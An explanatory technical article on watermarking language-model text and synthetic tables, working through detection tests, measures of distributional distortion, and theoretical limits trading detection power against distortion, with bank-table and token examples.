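# Watermarks in generated text and tables: the trade-off between detectability and distortion of the data distribution

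## How a watermark marks generated data, and why marking can distort it

A watermark in generated data is a statistical pattern that the producer adds with a secret key and can later recognise with the same key. The data may be text from a language model or a synthetic table, whose rows a program has invented to resemble those of a real table. The pattern lies in which words or values occur and how often they agree with what the key predicts, so a reader finds no added characters or label. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the current family of text methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google put a watermark named SynthID-Text into its Gemini assistant in 2024, and Anthropic announced a version of it for its Claude models in August 2026.

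Anthropic marks text to comply with the EU AI Act. Providers must make generated text detectable by machine from 2 August 2026, or from 2 December for systems already on the market (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Owners of tables also have a commercial motive for marking them. *Watermarking Generative Categorical Data* (Gu, He and Cheng, 2024) describes an owner who sells synthetic tables, gives each buyer's copy a different secret, and wants to prove later that a suspicious table is an illicit copy. It is less clear whether the legal duty also covers tables. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) count numbers in sequence as text if people can read and interpret them, but exclude output that passes only between machines, so the duty probably doesn't cover a table that goes straight into another program.

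Many watermarks change how often words or values occur. Distortion is the resulting difference between the distribution of the marked data and the one the generator was built to produce. How it arises, and why some schemes can avoid part of it, depends on how generators produce data.

### Drawing tokens and drawing rows

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software draws one token at random from these probabilities, called the next-token distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats.

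Anthropic gives the example of a text that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next-token distribution gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If a full stop then follows "overcast" with probability 0.5, the ending "overcast." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Continuing to multiply through the last token gives the probability of the whole text. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the joint distribution of a text as the product of its next-token distributions.

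A table generator draws rows instead. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues use, each row is an independent draw from one distribution over all the columns together. Take a synthetic table of bank customers with two yes/no columns, one for whether the customer has a mortgage and one for whether the customer has life insurance. The generator might draw rows with these probabilities:

| | Insured | Not insured | Total |
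|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No mortgage | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each whole row. The totals are the marginal distributions, one for each column. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities for one column when the value of the other is fixed. The probability of insurance is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 among customers with a mortgage and 0.2 among those without. The same marginals could also come from a table in which mortgages and insurance are independent, so accurate marginals alone would be of little use to an analyst who bought the table to study the link between them.

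A next-token distribution is also a conditional distribution, since it gives the probabilities of one token with the earlier tokens fixed.

### Keys and keyed hashes

The secret key is a string that only the owner knows. It enters the data through a keyed hash, a function that takes the key and some other input and returns a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but without the key the number is practically impossible to predict. Gu and colleagues built their keyed hash from SHA-1, a standard hash function. They joined the secret string to the data, computed the hash, and kept the remainder after dividing by the number of categories (two for a yes/no column). To check that the outputs behaved like fair draws, they ran 12,000 different secrets on a fixed input, for columns of three, five and ten categories, and found that each category came up about equally often.

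For text, the other input is usually the last few tokens. SynthID-Text, introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), hashes the four most recent tokens together with the key and uses the result as the seed for drawing the next token. A detector that holds the key can repeat the calculation from the text alone, without the language model.

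### A yes/no column with a thousand rows

Suppose the owner of the bank table marks the insurance column. For each row, the owner hashes the key and the customer number to get a "yes" or a "no" that looks random but that only the owner can recompute. With probability 0.1 for each row, the owner then overwrites the insurance entry with this keyed value. This probability is the replacement rate, which Gu and colleagues write as p_w in their scheme for categorical tables.

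To test a table, the owner recomputes the keyed value for every row and counts matches. In an unmarked table the keyed values are unrelated to the entries, so half the rows match by luck. In the marked table the overwritten tenth all match, and half of the remaining nine tenths do:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

With 1,000 rows, the owner expects 550 matches, compared with about 500 in an unmarked table. The count in an unmarked table varies by chance like the number of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √1000 / 2, or about 15.8. The z-score is the excess divided by that standard deviation, here 50 / 15.8, or about 3.2. The p-value, the probability that an unmarked table would have at least this many matches, is about 0.0008.

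This is an ordinary hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the data do not carry this key's watermark. The owner sets a threshold in advance, and the detector flags the data when the z-score exceeds it. The detector can make two errors. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the first as flagging a text that the watermarked model did not produce, whether it came from a person, the same model without the mark, or a model with some other watermark. The probability of this error is the false-positive rate. The second error is missing a marked text, and the detection power is the probability of flagging one. Raising the threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If the owner of the bank table accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is a z-score of about 2.33, or 537 matches in 1,000,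 and marked tables of this size reach it about 80% of the time. With 100 rows and the same replacement rate, the power falls to roughly one in ten, because the z-score grows only with the square root of the number of rows.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million unmarked texts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists this among the concerns OpenAI raised in 2024 when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

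The calculation also assumes that each row is an independent coin toss, which fails when the same input is hashed repeatedly. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this problem for text, where some short word sequences are far more common than others. Removing duplicates before scoring may not fix it, so the researchers tried many candidate keys and kept one whose p-values on unwatermarked text were close to evenly spread, as they should be. In the bank table, the problem would be severe if the owner hashed the mortgage column instead of the customer number. The key would then fix one prediction for all mortgage holders and another for everyone else, so an unmarked table might match in 80% of rows or in 20%, depending on the key.

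### What the mark does to the table

Overwriting a tenth of the entries changes only about a twentieth of them, since half already had the keyed value. The insurance column taken alone is still half "yes" and half "no". Its link with the mortgage column is weaker, though. Among mortgage holders the probability of insurance was 0.8, and it is now

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Among the others it has risen from 0.20 to 0.23. The gap between the two groups has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.54, a loss of one tenth. The keyed values don't depend on whether someone has a mortgage, so every overwritten row weakens the relationship. The same would happen to the insurance column's link with age, income or any other column in the table. Measures such as total variation distance and KL divergence express differences of this kind as a single number.

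The watermark distorts a column least when its two values are equally common. Suppose instead that 95% of customers have insurance. The keyed values are still fair coin tosses, so the match rate still rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and detection is as easy as before. But the share of uninsured customers nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%, so now even the column's marginal distribution is wrong.

The two columns differ in entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a draw is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of each p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, in bits. A fair yes/no entry has 1 bit, a 95-to-5 entry has about 0.29, and an entry that can take only one value has 0. In text, entropy varies from token to token. Choosing between "overcast" and "grey" at 0.6 and 0.4 carries 0.97 bits. Anthropic's opposite example is the sentence "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…",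 where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation, so a watermark could change the next word only by making the sentence false. He et al. proved a lower bound on how often any detector must miss marked text at a given false-positive rate and limit on distortion. The bound rises as the model's output becomes more predictable.

Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector detected 39% of the marked prose passages at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens it detected 59% on one model and 56% on the other. These figures may understate what an owner could achieve, because the test scored each text by a plain average instead of using the trained detector that also exists. On program code, which is far more predictable than prose, detection stayed near chance. Between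 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, which limits what a detector can do. Most of the code samples were also short, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of predictability.

### Two senses of "detectable"

Anthropic describes its pattern as undetectable to the reader but detectable to anyone who has the key. These are two different senses of "detectable", and much of the confusion about watermarks comes from mixing them up. The owner wants detection with the key, and detection power measures this. Anthropic currently limits this kind of detection to a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

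Detecting a watermark can also mean noticing it without the key. The owner does not want this, partly because an outsider who can find the pattern may be able to remove it. In the bank table, someone who looked only at the marked insurance column would see nothing odd. Someone who also had unmarked data from the same generator could see that the two columns agree in 80% of rows in the unmarked table but 77% in the marked one. With 10,000 rows of each, that difference is about five times its standard error, far too large for chance. The difference is the distortion itself, so keeping distortion low and keeping the mark hidden are closely related aims. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) develops that connection formally and shows that outsiders can notice many existing watermarks. It credits Christ and colleagues (2024) with exploring "undetectable" watermarks,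 meaning ones that only the key's holder can find.

Commercial AI-detection software belongs in neither group. It uses no key and checks for general features of machine-written prose, whether or not the text is watermarked, so its well-known errors are poor evidence about watermarks.

### Two routes to a mark

The bank table's owner changed the probabilities. Text schemes can do the same. The best-known one uses the key to pick a green list of favoured tokens at each step and raises their scores before the model samples a token. Raising the scores more makes the watermark easier to detect but also distorts the distribution more. The same trade-off applies when the owner edits a table after generation. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) calls it inherent to this way of marking, although the paper's own fidelity scores fell by no more than 0.01 at the settings used.

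The second route keeps the same probabilities and changes only how the computer draws the next word. To draw between "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4, a computer can take a random number between 0 and 1 and write "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. A watermark can take that number from the keyed hash of the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number generator. Over all possible keys, "overcast" still comes up 60% of the time, and the owner can recompute each number to check whether the words match.

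The qualification about all possible keys matters because, with one fixed key and the same preceding words, this simple scheme gives the same number every time. A hundred repetitions of the prompt would then yield the same word a hundred times instead of a mixture. Nemecek and colleagues report a milder effect in the published schemes, where any single response has its proper distribution but repeated responses to one prompt become more alike. They add that implementations vary the seed to limit this. SynthID-Text, presented by Dathathri and colleagues, has one setting that preserves the distribution on average and another that gives up some quality for a stronger signal.

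*Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) presents a version of the second route for tables, in which the marked data follow the original distribution in the limit as the data grow. The owner of a thousand-row table cannot tell from such a guarantee alone how much distortion to expect.

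## Choosing a measure of distortion

The owner of the bank table could truthfully report that the watermark changed 5% of the insurance entries, that it weakened the link between insurance and mortgages by a tenth, or that it left the share of insured customers unchanged. Cai and colleagues point out that the field has no common definition of distortion, so two papers that both report a small loss may have measured different things.

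### Total variation distance

Total variation distance compares two distributions P and Q over the same possible rows:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over every possible row x. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no row in common. After marking, the bank table has this joint distribution:

| | Insured | Not insured |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 0.385 | 0.115 |
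| No mortgage | 0.115 | 0.385 |

Each of the four probabilities has moved by 0.015, so the distance is ½ × 4 × 0.015 = 0.03.

This number is also the largest change in the probability of any event, which is how *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) defines it. An event is anything that is either true or false of a row. Here the largest change is in the probability that the two columns agree, which fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Any share that a buyer computes from the whole table is therefore off by at most three percentage points, sampling error aside. Shares within a small group can be off by much more. If a group makes up only 2% of customers, every insurance entry in that group could be wrong even with a distance of 0.03.

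The distance is also the smallest share of rows that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. That share is 3%, although the owner changed 5% of the rows, because some of the changes cancel out. Mortgage holders who lost their insurance entry make up 2% of the table and those who gained one make up 0.5%, a net loss of 1.5%. Customers without a mortgage show the reverse, a net gain of 1.5%.

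The owner has to estimate these probabilities from the rows, and the estimates can be mostly noise when there are many categories and few rows.

### KL divergence

A distance of 0.03 for one row does not determine the distance for a whole table, just as the distance for one token does not determine the distance for a whole text. Suppose two watermarks are each applied to a text of 100 independent tokens. The first changes an even choice between two words to a 51-to-49 choice at every position. The second is applied to a model that would otherwise write the same text every time, and gives a different word a 1% chance at every position. Both marks have a total variation distance of 0.01 per token. Over the whole text, the first has a distance of about 0.08 and the second 0.63, because 63% of the texts with the second mark contain at least one word that the unmarked model would never have written.

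Avital and colleagues state that when the parts are independent, the distance for the whole lies, up to constant factors, between the square root of the summed squares of the parts' distances and their sum, capped at 1. In the example those limits are 0.1 and 1, a range too wide to be much use. Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2022), in *On Approximating Total Variation Distance*, proved that computing the exact distance is #P-complete even when every part is a yes/no variable. This means that nobody knows an efficient exact method, though efficient approximations exist.

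KL divergence avoids this difficulty. With Q for the marked distribution and P for the unmarked one, it is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The value is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. For one row of the bank table it is

0.77 × ln(0.385 / 0.40) + 0.23 × ln(0.115 / 0.10) ≈ 0.0027 nats.

A text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio of its marked to its unmarked probability is a sum with one term per token. Cai and colleagues use this to show that the KL divergence between whole texts equals the sum, over all positions, of the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the marked texts that lead up to each position. A provider has both distributions while it generates a text, so it can add up these divergences along the way, and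 the total is an unbiased estimate of the divergence between whole texts. For a table with independent rows, the divergence is the sum of the rows' divergences, which is 2.7 nats for a thousand rows of the bank table.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts the total back into a limit on total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

The 51-to-49 mark has a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token, or 0.02 over 100 tokens, which limits the total variation distance to 0.10. The true value was 0.08. When the divergence is above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1, the largest value the distance can take, so it doesn't constrain the distance for the thousand-row bank table.

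The other mark in the example has an infinite KL divergence because it produces wrong words whose unmarked probability is zero. This can easily happen in tables too, where Gu and colleagues warn that overwriting entries can create combinations of categories that never occurred in the original, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. An analyst can avoid the infinity by giving every empty combination a small probability, but the divergence then depends on the probability chosen. Counting such rows separately is more informative. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) calls this check validity and measures it by how often rows break the table's own rules.

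### Perplexity

Total variation distance and KL divergence don't account for meaning. A watermark that changed every "grey" to "gray" would increase both, even though the text would mean the same thing. Many researchers therefore report perplexity, which roughly measures how natural a text is by how well a language model predicts it. An evaluation model, often the original model or a larger one, assigns a probability to each token. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(probability), so predictable text has a low perplexity. The usual measure of distortion is the average log-perplexity of marked texts minus that of unmarked ones.

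Cai and colleagues prove that this difference can be negative for a badly distorted model. Their construction is a model that always writes whatever the evaluation model considers most likely. Suppose the original model chooses between "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4, and also serves as the evaluation model. Its own texts have an average log-perplexity of

0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.67.

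A model that always writes "overcast" has a log-perplexity of ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. It scores better than the original, even though it never writes "grey". Its total variation distance from the original is 0.4 and its KL divergence is 0.51 nats.

A real watermark can fail in a similar way. Cai and colleagues mention a known problem with one scheme meant to be distortion-free, in which the model gets stuck repeating the same sentence. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. A steady or falling perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a watermark hasn't damaged the text, although a clear rise is good evidence that it has.

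### Columns alone and columns together

The simplest check on a marked table is to compare each column with its unmarked version. Suppose a column X is a fair coin toss and a second column Y always equals X. A watermark then replaces Y with fresh coin tosses. Both columns are still half heads and half tails, so a column-by-column check finds nothing wrong. The joint distribution has changed completely:

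| X, Y | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| heads, tails | 0 | 0.25 |
| tails, heads | 0 | 0.25 |
| tails, tails | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The joint total variation distance is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Half the rows now contain a combination that was impossible before.

Standard software also checks pairs of columns. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), a paper on generating private synthetic tables, describes two scores from the SDMetrics library. The Column Shapes score is an average over single columns, using one minus the total variation distance for categorical columns and one minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for numeric columns. The Column Pair Trends score is an average over pairs, comparing correlations when both columns are numeric and joint frequencies otherwise. The marked bank table has a perfect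 Column Shapes score of 1.00 and a Column Pair Trends score of 0.97.

With only two columns, the pair score reflects the damage well. In a wider table, the damage is averaged with pairs that the mark doesn't affect. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, and a mark on one column can affect only 19 of them. If the score for each of those 19 fell by 0.03, the overall score would fall by 0.003. A tiny drop in the average may therefore hide a real loss in the one relationship a buyer wants to study.

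Pass thresholds can also hide distortion. *Beyond Marginals* (2026), which proposes a set of tests for synthetic tables, passes a pair of categorical columns if Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, changes by less than 0.15. In the bank table it falls from 0.60 to 0.54, well within the limit, and the table would still pass if the owner had overwritten a fifth of the entries instead of a tenth. Such a limit may be reasonable for judging a generator, but it is too loose for judging a watermark, whose effect should be much smaller than the generator's own errors.

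The same paper adds a check on conditional distributions, because a correlation measures the strength of a relationship but not its shape. Its example is a generator that matches the overall distribution of salaries and their correlation with department, yet gives engineers and administrators the same range of pay.

A watermark can preserve the distribution of every pair of columns and still distort the joint distribution. Suppose a third column is "yes" exactly when two independent coin tosses differ. Any two of the three columns are independent, so a mark that scrambles the third column changes no pair's distribution, but the joint distance is again 0.5. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, describes a compromise called Statistical Fidelity, which averages the total variation distance over joint distributions of one to five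 columns. It would detect the distortion in this example, but averaging still dilutes damage to a single relationship.

### Classifiers and trained models

Another approach is a classifier two-sample test, in which an analyst mixes rows from two tables, trains a classifier to tell which table each row came from, and tests it on rows it has not seen. If a row is equally likely to come from either table, the best possible classifier is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, according to a formula that Avital and colleagues give. For the bank table, this probability is 51.5%.

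The classifier used in the test may do worse than the best possible one, and the test then understates the distortion. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with tables that kept each column's distribution but had no links between columns. The common version of the test uses logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each column separately. It scored these tables between 0.978 and 0.998, where 1 means that the classifier could not tell them from real data. This confirmed a weakness that earlier researchers had found. The pair score described above gave them 0.69 to 0.79, and a classifier built from boosted decision trees, which can use combinations of columns, separated them from real data almost perfectly. A good two-sample score for a watermark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classifier produced it.

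Zhang also shows how to tell whether a difference lies in the individual columns or in the links between them. The analyst shuffles each column separately in both tables, which removes the links, and runs the test again. Any difference the classifier still detects comes from the individual columns, and the drop from the first score reflects the links.

The remaining common score comes from training a model on the synthetic table and testing it on real data. It is the most direct measure of the table's usefulness to a buyer who wants to train that sort of model. In Zhang's experiments on census data, models had to predict the rarer of two outcomes. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of rare cases a model finds with the share of its rare-case predictions that are correct. A model trained on real data scored 0.71, while one trained on the table without links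 scored 0.10.

The F1 score is much less sensitive to moderate damage. When Zhang made a generator so small that its measured error in the links between columns doubled, the score did not change noticeably. An unchanged score is therefore reassuring about the task tested, but it is not a reliable guide for an analyst who wants to estimate a particular correlation.

### Numeric columns

Total variation distance can exaggerate the damage to a numeric column, because it counts a value as changed however small the change. If every salary in a table is a whole number of dollars and a watermark adds one cent to each, the distance is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is one cent. A limit on the largest cell change is stricter, since it applies to every value instead of the average.

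Different measures of distortion can give widely different results for the same watermark. *Watermarking Generative Tabular Data* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark that divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals, groups them in neighbouring pairs, and picks one interval of each pair for the green list. If the fractional part of a value falls outside the green list, the watermark moves it to a random point in the nearest green interval. With m green intervals, the Wasserstein distance for a table with p columns is at most √p / m, and no value moves by more than 1/m, or 0.001 with 1,000 green intervals. In a test on 1,000 correlated columns, the correlations changed by about 0.01 at most.

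But marking raises the probability that a value lies in a green interval from about 0.5 to 1, so the total variation distance for each column under that key is about 0.5. Both figures are correct. An economist who averages the column will not notice the mark, but an outsider who plots the digits after the decimal point finely enough will see that half of the range is empty.

The largest cell change depends on the unluckiest cell, so it can grow with the table. Ngo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data*, colour each interval red or green independently, which means that several red intervals can occur in a row and a value may have to cross all of them. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ no cell moves by more than

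(1 / 2b) × (log₂(mn / δ) + 1),

where b is the number of intervals, m the number of rows and n the number of marked columns. With 1,000 intervals, 10,000 rows, five marked columns and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.012, or twelve interval widths. Most cells move far less. The paper's limit on Wasserstein distance follows from this worst case, so it probably overstates the typical damage by a wide margin.

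Both measures depend on units. A change of 0.001 is negligible in a salary, but in a column of death rates around 0.001 it is as large as the rates themselves. Dividing each column by its standard deviation first helps. Neither measure works for unordered categories, since there is no natural distance between "mortgage" and "car loan".

Comparing column averages is easier than using the other measures, but it gives the owner little information about distortion. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* proves that its watermark leaves the mean of every column exactly unchanged in the rescaled data it operates on, while the correlations between columns shift.

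### One key or the average over keys

Each key produces its own marked distribution. A watermark is distortion-free on average if, in every context, averaging the marked next-token distribution over all possible keys gives the original distribution. Much of the literature omits "on average" and calls this property "distortion-free" or "unbiased". Cai and colleagues consider that misleading and prefer "marginally distortion-free".

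*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model produces strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely. The watermark draws one such string as its key and returns it for every request. Averaged over keys, the output has exactly the model's original distribution, but under any one key it is always the same string.

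Cai and colleagues relate the two kinds of distortion by an inequality. Write q for the marked distribution under one key, p for the original, and E for the average over keys. Then

KL(E[q] ‖ p) ≤ E[KL(q ‖ p)].

The left side is the distortion of the averaged distribution, which is zero for a watermark that is distortion-free on average. The right side is the average distortion under a single key, which can be large. In the earlier example, a keyed number decides between "overcast" and "grey". Under 60% of keys the word is always "overcast", a divergence of ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats. Under the other 40% it is always "grey", a divergence of ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats. The right side is therefore 0.67 nats, the entropy of the original choice, while the left side is zero.

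The same inequality holds for total variation distance, including in tables. Suppose the owner of the bank table again replaces a tenth of the entries but hashes the mortgage column instead of the customer number, so that the key fixes one insurance value for customers with a mortgage and one for those without. The distance is 0.02 if the key assigns "yes" to mortgage holders and "no" to the others, which reinforces the existing pattern, and 0.08 if it does the opposite. The average distance over the four possible assignments is 0.05, but averaging the four distributions first gives a distance of 0.03. Hashing the customer number avoids this dependence on the key, because each row gets its own keyed value and these values average out in a large table under any key.

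*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui et al., 2025) proves that no detectable text watermark can preserve the original distribution when someone repeats a prompt under a fixed key. Detection must work for at least some keys, and under those keys the distribution must differ from the original. Enough repetitions will reveal any such difference. The theorem does not establish how large the difference is or how many repetitions are needed to reveal it.

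In their first test, they generated one summary of each of 1,000 articles. Unmarked summaries had an average perplexity of 6.39, compared with 6.19 for those marked with EXP-Edit, a scheme that is meant to be distortion-free on average, and 8.37 for those with a strong green-list watermark. In a second test, they used ten prompts, generated 1,000 summaries of each under a fixed key, and compared the average perplexity for each prompt with that of unmarked summaries. The typical gap was 2.00 for EXP-Edit and 1.94 for the green-list watermark, against 0.18 between two unmarked batches. Ten prompts is a small sample, and comparing averages cannot detect every loss of variety, but the second test showed a change from EXP-Edit about as large as the green-list watermark's, which the first test did not show.

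A watermark can distort the distribution under a single key even when it causes little distortion on average over keys. Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. The average approximately describes the situation of someone who asks one question and reads one answer. A company that generates 10,000 product descriptions from one prompt depends on the distribution under the key in use, and so does anyone who buys a single watermarked table.

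### Which measure for which use

Whatever the measure, the right comparison is between marked and unmarked data from the same generator. Published scores for tables usually compare the marked table with real data, which mixes the watermark's distortion with the generator's own errors. Zhang found that a classifier could distinguish an unmarked synthetic table from real census data fairly often, so a watermark's effect may be small beside the generator's errors. Comparing two unmarked samples, as Wu and colleagues did, also helps because it shows how much samples differ by chance. A watermark has measurably distorted the data only if marked and unmarked samples differ clearly more than two unmarked samples do.

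| Use of the data | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and counts from a categorical table | Total variation distance on the joint distribution of the columns involved | Noisy when there are many combinations and few rows |
| Long texts, or a limit on distortion per token | KL divergence under the key in use | Infinite if the mark creates something impossible |
| Text that must read naturally | Perplexity, together with KL divergence | Can improve while the text gets worse |
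| Averages and totals from numeric columns | Wasserstein distance and largest cell change | Both depend on units and miss fine patterns |
| Studying how columns are related | Total variation distance or correlation for each pair that matters, not an average over all pairs | Misses links among three or more columns |
| Training a known kind of model | Performance of that model on real data | Insensitive to moderate damage |
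| Keeping the mark hidden from outsiders | Two-sample test with boosted trees, marked against unmarked | A better classifier might still find the mark |
| Many outputs from one prompt | Any of these measures, with the key held fixed | Needs many samples per prompt |

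## How much distortion a required detection rate demands

The holder of a key can detect a watermark only if marked data differ from unmarked data in some way that the key reveals, so a required detection rate implies a minimum amount of distortion. That minimum depends on how distortion is measured. Reliable detection always requires distorting the distribution under the single key in use, but the average distribution over all keys can stay undistorted if the text is unpredictable enough.

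### The limit for one fixed key

Fix a prompt and a key. Let P be the distribution of whole unmarked texts from the model, and Q the distribution of marked texts under this key. Write α for the false-positive rate on the unmarked texts and β for the share of marked texts that the detector misses, so the detection power is 1 − β. Cai and colleagues prove that every detector, however clever, satisfies

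α + β ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL(Q ‖ P))).

A detector that ignores the text and flags 1% of everything at random has a false-positive rate α of 0.01 and a miss rate β of 0.99. These add up to 1, so a sum near 1 means the detector is hardly better than guessing. If the total KL divergence is 0.01 nats, its square root is about 0.10 and the sum is at least 0.90. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would then miss at least 89% of the marked texts.

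The inequality follows in two steps. A detector's power minus its false-positive rate is the difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the set of texts it flags. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest such difference, so α + β is at least 1 − TV. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then caps TV at √(1 − exp(−KL)). Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly stricter 0.93 in this example but gives no information when KL exceeds 2 nats.

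A total of 0.01 nats is very little for a whole text. Because KL divergence adds up over tokens, a mark that costs 0.01 nats at every token soon leaves room for good detection:

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Sum of the two error rates is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.003 |

A mark far too weak to find in one sentence may thus be easy to find in a long article.

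The formula is correct but loose. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, worked out the exact minimum for a given pair of error rates:

KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ (1 − β) ln((1 − β) / α) + β ln(β / (1 − α)).

For a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 90%, the formula of Cai and colleagues requires 1.57 nats, while the true minimum is 3.82. The exact formula gives these minimum costs in nats for a whole text:

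| False-positive rate | Power 50% | Power 90% | Power 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |

Reducing false alarms requires much more distortion than reducing misses. Starting from 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate, raising the power to 99% requires another 0.7 nats of distortion, while cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million at the same 90% power requires another 8.3 nats.

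A detector can achieve a false positive rate α and a miss rate β only if the total variation distance between the distributions of marked and unmarked text is at least 1 − α − β. For a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, this minimum is 0.89. Reliable detection under a single key therefore requires the two distributions to be very different.

He, Xu and colleagues also show how to reach the minimum. The producer multiplies the probability of every text that the detector would flag by (1 − β)/α, here 90, and that of every other text by β/(1 − α), here about 0.1. One way to do this without changing the model is to generate complete drafts until one is released, releasing any draft that the detector flags and any other draft with a probability of about 0.1%. This takes an average of 90 drafts per released text, which few providers would pay for. The researchers tried the method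 on a survey table, treating each row as a possible output, and its KL divergence came close to the theoretical minimum. Another method, which needs less computation, draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest detector score. Its KL divergence stayed above the minimum.

Schemes that mark one token at a time also distort the distribution more than necessary. The mark from the previous section, for example, turns an even choice between two words into a 51-to-49 choice, with the key determining which word is favoured. It adds 0.0002 nats of distortion per token, so it reaches the minimum of 3.82 nats after about 19,000 tokens. But a match count, the best possible detector for this mark, needs about 32,500 tokens to achieve 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate, and by then the distortion is 6.5 nats. The excess arises because the mark keeps favouring matches even in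 texts that already have more than enough, whereas the optimal design treats all flagged texts alike.

### The limit for distortion averaged over keys

In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He and colleagues instead ask how many marked texts the detector must miss if the producer may change the distribution only slightly. The producer and the detector share a random value, which in practice comes from the secret key, and only marked text depends on it. The limit on change applies to the distribution averaged over all the shared values.

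The answer needs a few symbols:

- x is a whole text, and P(x) is the probability that the unmarked model writes it.
- Q̄(x) is the probability that the marked model writes x, averaged over the shared random values.
- α is now a cap on the false-positive rate that must hold for every possible source of unmarked text, including a person who always writes the same sentence.
- ε is a cap on the total variation distance between Q̄ and P.
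- β is the share of marked texts that the detector misses.
- (a)₊ equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise.

The limit is

β ≥ ( Σ (P(x) − α)₊ − min(ε, Σ (α − P(x))₊) )₊,

with both sums running over all possible texts.

If a source always writes one particular text x, the detector can flag x for at most a share α of the shared values, or the false alarm rate for this source would be too high. The marked model writes x with probability Q̄(x), so the probability that it writes x and the detector flags it is at most Q̄(x). This probability is also at most α, because the detector flags x for no more than that share of the values. Summing over all texts bounds the power by Σ min(Q̄(x), α), so the detector misses marked text with probability at least Σ (Q̄(x) − α)₊, the total of the probability above α that the model gives to each text.

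Without distortion, Q̄ equals P and the loss is the first sum in the formula. With distortion, the producer can move probability from texts whose probability is above α to texts below it. Each percentage point moved adds 0.01 to the total variation distance and lowers the miss rate by one percentage point. This continues until no text is above α, the total variation distance reaches ε, or the texts below α have all been raised to α. The second sum in the formula is the total probability that can be added to those texts before they reach α.

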